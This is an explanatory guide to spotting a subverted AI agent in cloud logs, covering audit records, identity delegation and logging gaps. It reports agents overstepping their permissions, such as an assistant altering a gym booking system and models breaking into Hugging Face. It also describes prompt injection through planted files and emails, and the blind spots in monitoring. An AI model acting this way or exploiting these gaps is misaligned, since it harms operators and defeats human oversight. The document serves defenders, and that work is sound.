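# Detecting a subverted AI agent in cloud logs

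## What is a subverted agent, and what do cloud systems record?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and services, choosing each step as it goes. Many organisations run agents in their own cloud accounts, on computing power and storage rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud. These agents hold valid credentials, often with broad permissions. A subverted agent works against its operator's intent, either pursuing its own aim or following an outsider's instructions. Because its requests carry valid credentials, the provider accepts them and logs them as authorised. Detecting a subverted agent from cloud logs therefore means distinguishing its requests from the routine requests of legitimate automation.

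Legitimate automation includes scripts, scheduled jobs and deployment pipelines (software that installs new versions of other software). It also includes agents doing what their operators set them up to do, and these make the comparison much harder. Code-based systems have automated cloud work for well over a decade, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such systems are predictable because, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out, anyone can list the calls that a conventional service may make by reading its code. Nobody can do this for an agent, because the model picks each action and composes the details while it runs. "An agent will attempt things nobody anticipated,"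 the paper says, adding that this is the agent's purpose. An unfamiliar request from a nightly script therefore suggests that somebody has changed the script or is using its credentials, while the same request from an agent may only mean that it solved a new problem.

### How software gets permission to act

A company might keep invoices, backups and customer exports in storage buckets, which are named containers for files in a cloud account, and use an AI agent to maintain them. The agent deletes files that have passed their retention date, moves rarely used ones to cheaper storage, and investigates when a bucket suddenly doubles in size. To do this, it has to list buckets and read, move and delete files. Unless a bucket is open to the public, the cloud provider refuses any request that doesn't come from an identity with permission to make it.

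People get such an identity by signing in, but software needs one created for it. Google Cloud calls this identity a service account, and on AWS a role serves the same purpose. According to AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM stands for identity and access management), a role belongs to no single person, and any user, program or service that the account's owner trusts can "assume" it. The owner attaches a trust policy, which lists who or what may assume the role, and a permissions policy, which lists the allowed actions and the resources they apply to. The storage agent's permissions policy might let it read, move and delete files in all of the company's buckets.

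A role has no password. Whoever assumes it receives temporary credentials, which are keys that last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. AWS rejects the keys once they expire, but the holder can request new ones as long as it still has permission to do so. On a rented virtual machine, renewal is automatic. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new keys become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copied key, but it does little to limit a subverted agent, which keeps receiving new keys for as long as it runs. Every application on the machine can use these credentials, so the role's name in a log entry does not by itself identify the program that made the request.

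AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises a dedicated role for each type of agent, apart from the roles that people use, and warns against several agents sharing one service account. Even if the company has followed that advice and no other program uses the storage agent's role, the role's permissions are still likely to be broad. Security practice is to grant "least privilege", meaning no more permission than the task needs, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish it for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". For example, an agent investigating why a bucket has grown must be able to look into buckets that nobody named in advance. The permissions policy can limit which actions the agent takes and where, but not its reasons for taking them.

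### The three kinds of record

Audit logs are the cloud provider's record of requests to its services. The provider's own systems write them, so neither the customer nor the agent composes the entries. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes them as a way to answer "who did what, where, and when?", and the AWS counterpart is CloudTrail. A management event is a logged request that creates, changes or inspects cloud resources and permissions, such as a request to create a bucket. A data event is a logged request that reads or writes the contents of a resource, such as a stored file. AWS gives every account a searchable history of the past 90 days of management events, which nobody can alter. A company that wants to keep more has to set up its own store, often by having CloudTrail deliver copies to a storage bucket. The storage agent should have no rights over that bucket. The customer's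 administrators decide which staff may read the logs. In Google Cloud, the ordinary log-viewing role lets staff read the record of administrative changes, but they need a stronger role to read the record of access to data.

Identity and sign-in logs record who or what signed in, when, from where, and which credentials the system then issued. The identity provider, the service that checks the sign-in, writes these logs, and identity administrators and security staff read them. Sometimes the cloud provider is also the identity provider. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* lists users' sign-ins to the AWS console among the management events that CloudTrail logs. But many companies keep their staff directory with a different firm, so the record of the original sign-in is outside the cloud account. Even when one company provides both services, their logs may be separate. Audit logs from Google Workspace,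 Google's office software, appear in Google Cloud only if the customer has turned on data sharing between them, according to Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*. An agent does not sign in as a person does. The nearest equivalent is the issue of its temporary credentials, which happens routinely and looks the same on the day the agent goes wrong.

Workload telemetry comes from the running machine, container or network, and includes the processes that started and the connections that the machine opened. (A workload is an application together with the resources it runs on, and a container is a sealed-off package in which one program runs.) The operating system and monitoring software that the company installs produce some of it, and network equipment or the provider's network service records the traffic. The company's operations and security teams usually read it. Telemetry can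 show the storage agent's program launching a second program or connecting to a server outside the cloud. The audit log records neither event, because neither is a request to one of the provider's services.

Many agent systems also keep an agent trace, a record of the prompts the model received, the text it produced and the tools it called. The trace comes closest to showing the agent's reasons, but the agent's own software writes it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a record's trustworthiness depends on who wrote it and who could change it. By that test, the provider's audit log is more trustworthy than the trace. Zhao also notes that in any log, including the provider's, no field in a record reveals an event that was never logged.

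### Theft, hijacking and misalignment

An agent's identity can be misused in three different situations. In the first, an outsider copies the agent's credentials and uses them from another machine. AWS's page on machine credentials warns that some services, such as web proxies, can expose a machine's keys when they make requests on its behalf. Nobody has subverted the agent itself in this case, and it may continue its normal work while the thief uses its identity. The case is included for comparison because the logs show the same role and defenders have long experience of it.

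In another, the agent stays where it is and an outsider steers it. Attackers typically hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes how text in a phishing email could cause an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. For the storage agent, the text might be in a file that somebody uploads to a bucket. Identity checks do not stop this. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, explains that the widely used OAuth protocol confirms that a token is valid and covers the requested kind of access, but does not stop an attacker's input from causing a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges against the wrong target.

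In the remaining situation, no outsider is involved, and a misaligned agent pursues an aim that its operator did not intend. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists this risk, of "uncompromised models" that pursue misaligned objectives, separately from attacks such as planted instructions. It also lists models with a deliberately planted backdoor, which in a cloud log would resemble a hijacked agent, with the right identity on the usual machine. Misalignment in this sense can occur without a grand plan. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted the class but had not approved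 the method.

In a more serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's own models used exposed credentials, among other means, to break into the AI company Hugging Face with no outside attacker, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Agents can also misbehave without breaking through security controls. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one security challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their test environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, attributes this to a gap between what the agents could do and what their operators meant them to do. The storage agent has the same gap because it can access every bucket.

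The table shows what each situation would change in the record. The entries are expectations based on how credentials and agents work, and individual cases will differ.

| Feature of the record | Stolen credentials, used elsewhere | Agent hijacked in its usual place | Misaligned agent in its usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | Usually changes | Same | Same |
| Software name | Often changes | Usually the same | Usually the same |
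| Actions | Often new for this role | New ones, or usual ones on a different target | New ones, or usual ones on a different target |
| Order of actions | Follows the intruder's plan | May change once the agent has read the planted text | May change at any point, or never |
| Volume | Often rises | May rise | May rise |
| Purpose | The intruder's; absent from the log | The outsider's; absent from the log | The agent's own; absent from the log |

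If a thief sends requests from another machine, the defender can compare their source with where the company's agent runs, without understanding the agent's job. This check doesn't help with a hijacked or misaligned agent, because its requests come from the company's own machine. The defender must instead judge the agent's behavior, which can vary from day to day for legitimate reasons. It is also hard to tell a hijacked agent from a misaligned one using the audit log. The planted text arrived in a file, and the log has at most one entry, among thousands, showing that the agent read that file.

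### One read request, two purposes

Suppose the storage agent is clearing out old customer exports and opens one to check whether it duplicates another. If the company has turned on data event logging, the audit log records the agent's role, the read operation, the bucket, the file and the time. CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default, and Google Cloud leaves most of its data-access logs off by default because they can grow very large, so many accounts would have no record of the read.

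Now suppose the agent opens the same file because it is following planted instructions to collect customer lists, or because it wants the lists for its own purposes. A request to read a file doesn't show whether the task needs the file, so the provider receives the same request and writes the same log entry.

An operator could try to add the reason. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* describes a way for callers to attach custom information to their entries, so the storage agent could in principle attach a task number to every read. This would help if the agent were honest, but a subverted agent's stated reason would still be its own account, and recording it in the provider's log would not make it more reliable. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public, among other questions, "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" Human intent is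 also hard to recover from logs. In Zhao's worked example, an agent sends an email after a person clicks to confirm it, and even a complete set of records cannot establish what the person meant by the click.

A subverted agent's purpose tends to become visible in its later actions. A customer list is of little use to an outsider until it leaves the company, and an agent that copies the list to an unfamiliar account has made a request that its ordinary work does not explain. Other harms take only one step. If the agent deletes a backup that the company should have kept, that looks like the permitted deletions it performs every night. How much a defender can learn from the logs therefore depends on which differences between a subverted agent and a sound one are recorded, and which exist only in the agent's purpose.

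## What does one audit record say, and what does it leave out?

CloudTrail writes a separate record, made up of named fields and their values, for each request it logs. In the second part of its guide to investigating incidents with CloudTrail, AWS goes through four records from one case. An outsider used a flaw in a web application to get the temporary credentials of the machine running it, which had a role called webdev, and then tried to create a new user in the account. AWS refused the request, and CloudTrail recorded it. A record of an AI agent's request would have the same fields, so this case, though it involved no subverted agent, helps show which fields could expose one.

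### One record, field by field

| Field | Value for the refused request | What an investigator can infer | Does the caller control the value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity type | Assumed role | The caller held temporary credentials for a role | No, AWS derives it from the credentials |
| Role | webdev | Which permissions applied, and which system should have been using them | No |
| Session name | The ID of the virtual machine | Which machine received the credentials | Not here, but often yes |
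| Time | 22 September 2025, 15:53:49 UTC | When AWS completed the request | Only by choosing when to act |
| Service and action | IAM, CreateUser | The caller wanted a new user in the account | It chooses the action but cannot relabel it |
| Source address | Absent from AWS's extract; 75.3.231.105 in the next record | Where the request came from | Only by choosing where to send it from |
| Software name | AWS's command-line tool, on Windows | Which program the caller used, if the text is true | Yes |
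| Read-only flag | False | The request would have changed something | Only by choosing the action |
| Error code | AccessDenied | The role lacked permission, so nothing changed | No |

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines these fields, and AWS supplies most of the values. For example, the time comes from the clock of the AWS machine that handled the request. The session name and the software name need to be interpreted more carefully.

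On a rented virtual machine, AWS sets the session name to the machine's ID, which let the investigators trace the stolen webdev credentials to one web server. The name shows which machine AWS issued the credentials to, and it stays the same if somebody copies them and uses them elsewhere. But a program that assumes a role itself can choose the session name. In the first part of the guide, AWS describes an intruder who named a session "dev-migration-script" and then deleted a financial report, a customer database and a backup. The name looked routine, but the investigators compared it with the source address and the company's deployment history and found that nobody had authorised a migration.

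The caller also supplies the software name, much as a web browser identifies itself to a website. An unusual name can still expose a thief. If the webdev role normally appears with the name of a web application's software, a request that names a command-line tool on Windows is worth investigating. The expected name is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. With a hijacked agent, the name would be accurate but wouldn't help detect the hijacking, because the usual program really did send the request.

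The source address is stronger evidence, since the caller does not write it into the record. The same address appeared in the second record of the webdev case, six minutes after the refused request, and in the third, which helped the investigators connect them. When an AWS service makes a request for a customer, the field holds the service's name instead of an address. A related field, invokedBy, appears only in those records. AWS treats its absence from the webdev records as confirmation that the caller was acting directly and not through a legitimate service. That reasoning does not work for every agent, because an agent that runs on a company's own rented machine also calls AWS directly. Its records lack the field whether or not it has been subverted.

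The read-only flag shows whether an operation only reads data or can change something. Listing the available AI models is read-only, for example, but creating a user is not. Sorting by the flag saves time by separating reads from changes, but it doesn't reveal "the intent behind an action," as the guide claims. Someone who wants to steal data may need only read operations, and a storage agent's legitimate work includes many deletions.

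Error codes have a similar weakness. An innocent agent working on an unfamiliar problem may have requests refused, and a subverted agent with broad permissions may never have one refused. The webdev thief left an unfamiliar program name, an outside address and a refused request, but a hijacked storage agent would leave none of these when reading a file it has permission to read.

### Which requests leave a record

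All this assumes that CloudTrail recorded the request. By default, it logs management events but not data events. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists two other types that are off by default: network activity events (requests that pass through a customer's private connection to an AWS service) and Insights events (which flag unusual rates of activity). The attempt to create a user was a management event, so an account with default settings would have a record of it.

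Most of the storage agent's work consists of data events. With the default settings, CloudTrail would record the agent listing the account's buckets or changing a bucket's settings, but not the files it opened or deleted. For the three deleted files, the detailed evidence AWS prints of the copying and deletions comes from the storage service's own access log.

To record data events, a customer has to name each type of resource it wants to cover, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. It can then narrow the logging to certain buckets or folders, or to write requests only. In one of AWS's examples, the customer has turned on logging for a single bucket, so CloudTrail records an upload to that bucket but not an upload to a second one. This makes sense for a program that uses predictable resources, but with an agent, the company has to guess in advance which resources a subverted one would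 use.

Companies usually narrow what they log to save money. AWS delivers the first copy of management events free and charges $2.00 per 100,000 for further copies. Data events cost $0.10 per 100,000. If the storage agent made ten million file requests a month, recording them would cost $10. But the charge applies to requests from every program that uses the same buckets. A business whose applications make ten billion such requests a month would pay $10,000, plus the cost of storing and searching the records.

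Google Cloud divides its logs differently from AWS. Its Admin Activity logs record changes to resources, and customers cannot turn them off. Its Data Access logs record reads and writes of the data stored in a resource, as well as reads of the resource's configuration. Google leaves most Data Access logs off by default, with BigQuery, its data-analysis service, as the main exception. If an agent lists the buckets in an account and checks who has access to them, but changes nothing, a default AWS account records management events, while a default Google Cloud account records almost nothing.

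Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, also records changes to resources by default and requires customers to turn on logs of what programs do with the contents. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, keeps separate sign-in logs for service principals, which are identities for applications, and managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles. Each entry shows when an identity obtained a token and for which service. The program may then use that token for many requests. A sign-in log could show that the storage agent gained access to the storage service at two in the morning, but not which files it opened. The nearest AWS equivalent is the record of a request to assume a role. According to AWS, this record lets an investigator connect the role's later calls with the account or service that requested it.

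### The Exchange Online intrusion of 2023

In the summer of 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 read the email of US government officials, and the case showed how much difference one type of record can make. This account comes mainly from the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which links the group to the Chinese state. The group had acquired a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for signing tokens, the digital passes that prove who a user is, and could use it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The service accepted the intruders as valid users. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary,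 and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department was the first victim to notice. Its licence included the MailItemsAccessed event, which Exchange Online records when someone opens items in a mailbox. The department's security staff had used three years of experience with odd mailbox access to list the applications that normally accessed mailboxes and write an alert, called Big Yellow Taxi, for departures from that pattern. On 16 June 2023 the alert went off several times, and the department contacted Microsoft and CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) explains that the events carried the ID of an application that did not normally open mail in the department's systems.

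The activity could have passed for normal, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before. The staff rated the alert as moderate but investigated anyway. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or compromised a device, and discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity. CISA later reproduced the way the intruders had extracted the mail and concluded that they could not have done so without generating MailItemsAccessed events.

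The same intruders breached the Commerce Department, which did not have the licence for fuller logging. It learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft to 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. The department could not check these dates itself. Microsoft turned on the fuller logging once it knew of the intrusion, but it had never collected the earlier events for customers without the licence. British victims also lacked the logs, which made it hard for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

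Paying for the log would not have been enough, either. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed these events in detail, because there were so many, and that smaller organisations would struggle to do so. The State Department's method worked because the forged tokens came with an unfamiliar application ID. A hijacked AI email agent would open the same messages under its usual ID, so a rule that looks for unfamiliar applications would miss it.

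Microsoft changed its terms within weeks. In July 2023, its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced a plan to move detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log data into the standard tier at no additional cost. Microsoft also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. It planned to start the rollout in September 2023, but a later notice to administrators scheduled the standard release of the new events for June to September 2024. By January 2025, when CISA (2025) published a guide to the new logs, the standard tier included mail-access events. Two events that record what users search for in email and documents were still off by default in early 2024, although Microsoft called them critical for capturing intruders' behaviour.

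The Cyber Safety Review Board said that selling detailed security logs as a paid extra "should stop." It recommended that providers across the industry record all access to customers' business data, supply the records without charge and keep them for at least six months. AWS's current terms for data events fall short of this because customers have to turn the events on and pay for them. A company that discovers in December that its storage agent went wrong in October could be in the same position as the Commerce Department, with logging newly turned on but no records of the earlier activity.

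### What no audit record holds

Even full coverage would leave out what an agent and its model send each other. In the webdev case, about an hour and a half after the refused request, the intruder moved to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, in a different region. CloudTrail recorded a call to a model named Nova Pro, with 944 tokens of input and 126 of output (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). The record has no field for the question or the answer. The call was suspicious only because a web application's role had made it, and the customer confirmed that the application had no business reason to use Bedrock. The same record would be ordinary for an agent, which calls a model all day.

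Records of reads from storage have a similar gap. CloudTrail has a field for the results of a request, but AWS documents that the field is empty for read-only operations. So a data event can show that the storage agent opened a customer export, but not what was in the file or what the agent did with it afterwards. The agent might have compared it with another file and discarded it, or copied the customers' names into a message.

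AWS recommends two further records for AI workloads. Bedrock's model invocation log contains the full prompts a model received and the full responses it gave. An application trace, which is another name for the agent trace, shows the order in which an agent used its tools during a session and how long each step took. AWS offers this trace through AgentCore Observability. Suppose the storage agent reads a file containing planted instructions and then deletes a backup. If the company had turned on all three records, each would cover a different part of the incident.

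| Record | What it would contain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail, with data events on | The role read the file and later deleted the backup, with the time of each request | What the file contained, and why the agent deleted the backup |
| Model invocation log | The planted text in the prompt, and the model's response calling for the deletion | Whether the deletion took place |
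| Application trace | The agent used its file-reading tool and then its deletion tool | Anything the agent's software did not report |

An investigator would need to match the three to one another, and each is available only under certain conditions. The customer must have turned on model invocation logging beforehand, because AWS warns that nobody can recover the prompts and responses otherwise. That log covers only models that run on Bedrock, so a company whose agent uses a model hosted elsewhere would need records from the host or from its own software. CloudTrail may also lack an entry for the model call. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classifies model requests made through bedrock-mantle, a second entry point to Bedrock, as data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default. Stored prompts contain whatever the agent has read, including customer data, so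 the invocation log becomes one more sensitive store for the company to guard.

The invocation log may be worth all of this if the agent was hijacked. If planted instructions appear in the prompt and the model requests the deletion right afterwards, the investigator has good evidence of what happened. With a misaligned agent, there are no planted instructions to find. The prompt might contain only the operator's ordinary instructions and a list of files, and the response might request the deletion with a plausible explanation or none. The log would record the response exactly, but the investigator would still have to decide whether to believe it.

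## Can identity systems show which agent acted, and for whom?

Before investigators can judge why an agent deleted a backup, they need to know which agent it was and whether it was working for somebody. If the company runs only one agent, and that agent has its own role, the role's name in the audit log is enough. But suppose the company now runs several agents, and Maria in the finance department can ask the storage agent to find old files for her. The company could give the agent access in four ways, and each would put a different name in the log.

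### Four ways to give an agent access

| Arrangement | Name in the audit log | What investigators still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents share one service account | The shared account | Which agent made the request, and for whom |
| The agent uses Maria's own token | Maria | Whether Maria or an agent made the request |
| The agent has its own identity | The storage agent | Whether anybody asked for the work |
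| Delegation: the token names both | Maria and the storage agent | Whether the request was what Maria wanted |

When several agents share an account, the account name in the log doesn't show which of them acted. If the agents run on separate virtual machines, the machine's ID in the session name may still distinguish them, but entries from agents on the same machine may look identical. If the company disables the account to stop one agent, it also stops the others.

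When an agent uses a person's token, the log can show that "user X did Y" even though the agent did it, warns *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from Auth0, a company that sells sign-in systems. If the agent goes wrong, investigators start with the wrong suspect. *AI Agent Identity*, from Zitadel, another identity vendor, says this most commonly happens when someone pastes a personal access token (a key that a person creates for use in software) into the agent's settings. Zitadel gives no figures, but the shortcut is tempting because it takes a minute and often gives the agent access to everything the key's owner can reach. Coding assistants on developers' computers create a similar problem. AWS notes that they use whatever credentials the developer has configured, often an administrator's, and that the developer's company granted those permissions on the assumption that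 a person would think before deleting anything.

Giving the agent its own identity fixes both problems. That may be all the company needs for a nightly clean-up that runs without anyone requesting it. But when Maria and forty colleagues can all give the agent work, the log shows only that the storage agent opened a file, and investigators have to look elsewhere to find out who asked.

The best evidence on how common these arrangements are is a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). It found that 52% of organisations run agents under an application or workload identity, 43% under a shared or generic service account, 36% under a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% under a human user's identity. Another 12% were unsure. The figures add up to more than 100% because many organisations use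 several arrangements. The survey counted organisations, not agents, so a company with one agent under a dedicated identity and fifty on a shared account would appear in both groups.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) found that 32% of organisations could tell the two apart "very clearly". The 68% it reports as unable to do so clearly is everyone else, including people who may have chosen a slightly weaker answer. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The results are good evidence that shared and borrowed identities are common, but they record what staff believe, and nobody checked the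 answers against logs. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, with the identity company Strata, found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use static keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords.

### Delegation, step by step

The usual way to put two names in one credential is a standard known as RFC 8693, published in January 2020. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two things that an agent might do with Maria's authority. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only Maria, and the service that receives it can't tell them apart. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her. If Maria asks the storage agent to find some customer exports, delegation works like this:

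1. Maria signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent asks the company's authorization server, the service that issues tokens, for a new one. It sends Maria's token as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It can also state which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. Maria's token may contain a field, may_act, identifying who is allowed to act for her.
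4. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the file service.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-service",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "storage-agent" },
  "scope": "read-exports",
  "exp": 1796479500
}
```

The first two fields give the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The subject field, "sub", identifies Maria, whose authority the agent is using. The actor field, "act", identifies the agent. The scope limits what the agent may do. The last field gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 14:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. With this token, the file service can log that the storage agent read an export on Maria's behalf, and which permission it used.

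The service may not do so, because the standard defines the exchange and the fields but not what anybody must log. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can only produce impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, whether the new token contains both names depends on the server's policy. A product can therefore support the standard and still leave the agent out of the log. Zitadel says its own product can issue tokens with both names, but that its audit trail records the issue of the token and a "User impersonated" event, not each action the agent then takes.

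Longer delegation chains are harder to trace. If the storage agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the server can nest the actor fields, with the current agent outermost and earlier agents inside. Jones and colleagues specify that services must ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request, so their names serve only as a record. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across different types of token, or to classify what kind of actor it is. A person can guess from the name "storage-agent" that the actor is an AI agent, but monitoring software needs a reliable field for the actor's type.

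### What survives when one AWS role assumes another

CloudTrail identifies callers mainly by their roles, so a company on AWS has to record any further names in other fields. It can choose from three, which differ most when an agent uses one role to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. For example, Maria's request might go to a general assistant, which uses its own role to assume the storage role and fetch the files.

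| Field | Where it appears in CloudTrail | What happens when the session assumes another role |
|---|---|---|
| Session name | In the records of that session's requests | The new session gets a new name |
| Session tags | In the record of the request to assume the role | AWS drops them, unless the caller marked them as transitive |
| Source identity | In the records of the session's requests, with some exceptions | It carries over, and nobody can change it |

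The session name is the weakest for this purpose, because the assistant supplies a new one when it assumes the storage role. AWS advises developers to include the first agent's name in the second session's name, which works if every agent's software follows the convention. A company can enforce part of this convention with a role trust policy that rejects sessions with the wrong name.

Session tags are labels with a name and a value, such as "requested by" and "Maria". In AWS's example of a chain of three roles, two tags that the caller marked as transitive in the first session reach the third, but a tag attached to the second role applies only to that role's session. To find the tags for an agent's file read, investigators may have to take the session name from the record of the read, find the request that started the session, and look up the tags there.

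Source identity suits long chains better. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, the value stays the same for the whole session and for any later role in the chain, and AWS denies requests to replace it. If each agent has its own role, the role identifies the agent and the source identity can identify Maria, which comes close to a delegation token. But AWS doesn't control what the first caller puts in the field. Investigators can rely on Maria's name to some extent if it comes from the company's sign-in system, but if the agent's own software fills it in, a subverted agent could name anyone the role's policy permits. CloudTrail also omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a signed-in employee.

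### What the providers now record

AWS mainly advises customers to use ordinary roles for agents, starting each role's name with a recognisable prefix and adding a tag that marks it as an agent's. It advises searching by name first because some events don't include the tag. When an agent acts for an application's user, AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, checks the user's token and returns one that identifies both the user and the agent. But the agent still reaches AWS's own services through an ordinary role, so the CloudTrail record of a file read would probably show only the role, unless the developers also passed on the user's name as a source identity or tag.

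AWS uses a different method to identify agents that borrow a developer's role. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and AWS runs MCP servers that mark the requests passing through them. In AWS's sample record of a file read under a developer's role, the invokedBy, source address and software name fields all contain the name of AWS's MCP server. Investigators can then separate the agent's requests from the developer's, but they lose the original source address, one of the better clues to stolen credentials. CloudTrail classifies these requests as data events, so the company has to turn on logging for them. If the agent can also run commands on the developer's machine, some of its requests may bypass the server and look like the developer's own. AWS recommends restricting the role and removing general-purpose tools from agents that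 can do without them.

Google Cloud gives each agent its own identity, tied to the resource that hosts it. It also binds the agent's tokens to a certificate, so by default a stolen token won't work on another machine. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the logs show both the agent and the user when the agent acts for somebody, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. Agent identities work on three Google services, and on Agent Runtime an agent runs under a service account unless its developers choose an agent identity. If the company deletes an agent and deploys an exact copy, the copy gets a new identity. This shows which deployment acted, but software that had learned the old agent's behavior would have to learn the copy's from scratch.

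In Microsoft's Entra ID, the agentType field distinguishes agents from ordinary users and applications, and another field links each agent to the template the company used to create it. If one agent goes wrong, investigators can look up the others built from the same template. But Microsoft still records agents' activity under its older categories. Creating an agent appears as "Add service principal", and agents' sign-ins may be in any of four logs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that customers' existing alerts don't recognise the new values, so a company could miss information it already has.

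Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes the most detailed record of a chain of agents. Snowflake, a platform for storing and querying company data, marks whole sessions as agent-driven. Its query history shows the type of agent that ran each query, and its access history lists the agents involved, from the one nearest the data to the one at the top. The monitoring company Datadog keeps a similar record of actions taken inside its own product. When one of its agents acts for Maria, the audit trail puts the agent in the user field and Maria in a separate "delegator" field. An investigator who searched for Maria only in the user field would miss what agents did for her.

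An agent running on a pasted personal token, which Zitadel considers the most common case, gets no label in Snowflake or Datadog. Snowflake doesn't treat a session as agentic if the agent connects for a user with only a personal access token. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* states that the audit trail doesn't distinguish customers' own agents, or those of other companies, from ordinary use of keys and tokens. Both systems therefore label an agent only if the customer has registered it or connected it by a supported route.

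### Does a correct name expose a subverted agent?

Identity vendors have a good case that companies should first give each agent its own identity. If a backup disappears and twenty agents share an account, investigators may have to go through the traces of all twenty. With separate identities, they can start with the agent whose identity was used to delete the backup.

Separate identities also let the company stop one agent and leave the rest running. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, disabling an agent's identity or revoking its tokens was the most common way to contain it, at 49%, ahead of shutting down its environment, at 42%. Where several agents work for several people, the company may want to withdraw one delegation without disabling the whole agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes a system named VERA that can do this, so that a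 shared agent keeps any access it has through other valid delegations.

Revocation may take a few minutes to work. Under the token-exchange standard, cancelling Maria's original token doesn't automatically cancel the token the agent obtained with it. A service that checks tokens without contacting the authorization server will accept the agent's token until it expires, so Zitadel recommends lifetimes of minutes. An agent can still delete many files in five minutes, but a short-lived token is far safer than a key with no expiry date.

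All of this helps once somebody suspects the agent, but it does much less to raise suspicion. Suppose the storage agent, working for Maria, opens a file with planted instructions and then reads customer records she never asked for. The token correctly names both Maria and the storage agent. The subject field shows whose authority the agent used, but a hurried investigator could easily think it means Maria wanted the records.

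The security company Red Canary has built a series of investigations around agents that Entra identifies correctly. In one scenario, an agent with its own identity makes unauthorised changes to the company's Entra settings that could give it more privileges. In another, an agent with its own user account sends a colleague a suspicious link. Investigators can use the identity fields to decide where to begin, but they have to examine the agent's actions to work out whether something is wrong.

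Checking each permission separately can miss a harmful combination of actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email. Each action is within the agent's authority, but the token doesn't forbid combining them to send confidential documents to an outsider. The paper also points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't limit the authority being delegated. A token can list three agents in the right order and still give the last one all of the first one's permissions.

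Defenders can argue that a good identity system should also limit what each agent can do. If each identity has only the permissions its current task needs, a subverted agent will sometimes request something it can't have, and the provider will refuse and record the refusal. In one method AWS describes, the agent's software assumes a role with an extra policy each time the agent uses a tool, and the agent gets only the permissions that both the role and that tool's policy allow. Snowflake lets administrators set a similar limit that applies only while an agent is active, so Maria could change a table herself but an agent working for her could only read it.

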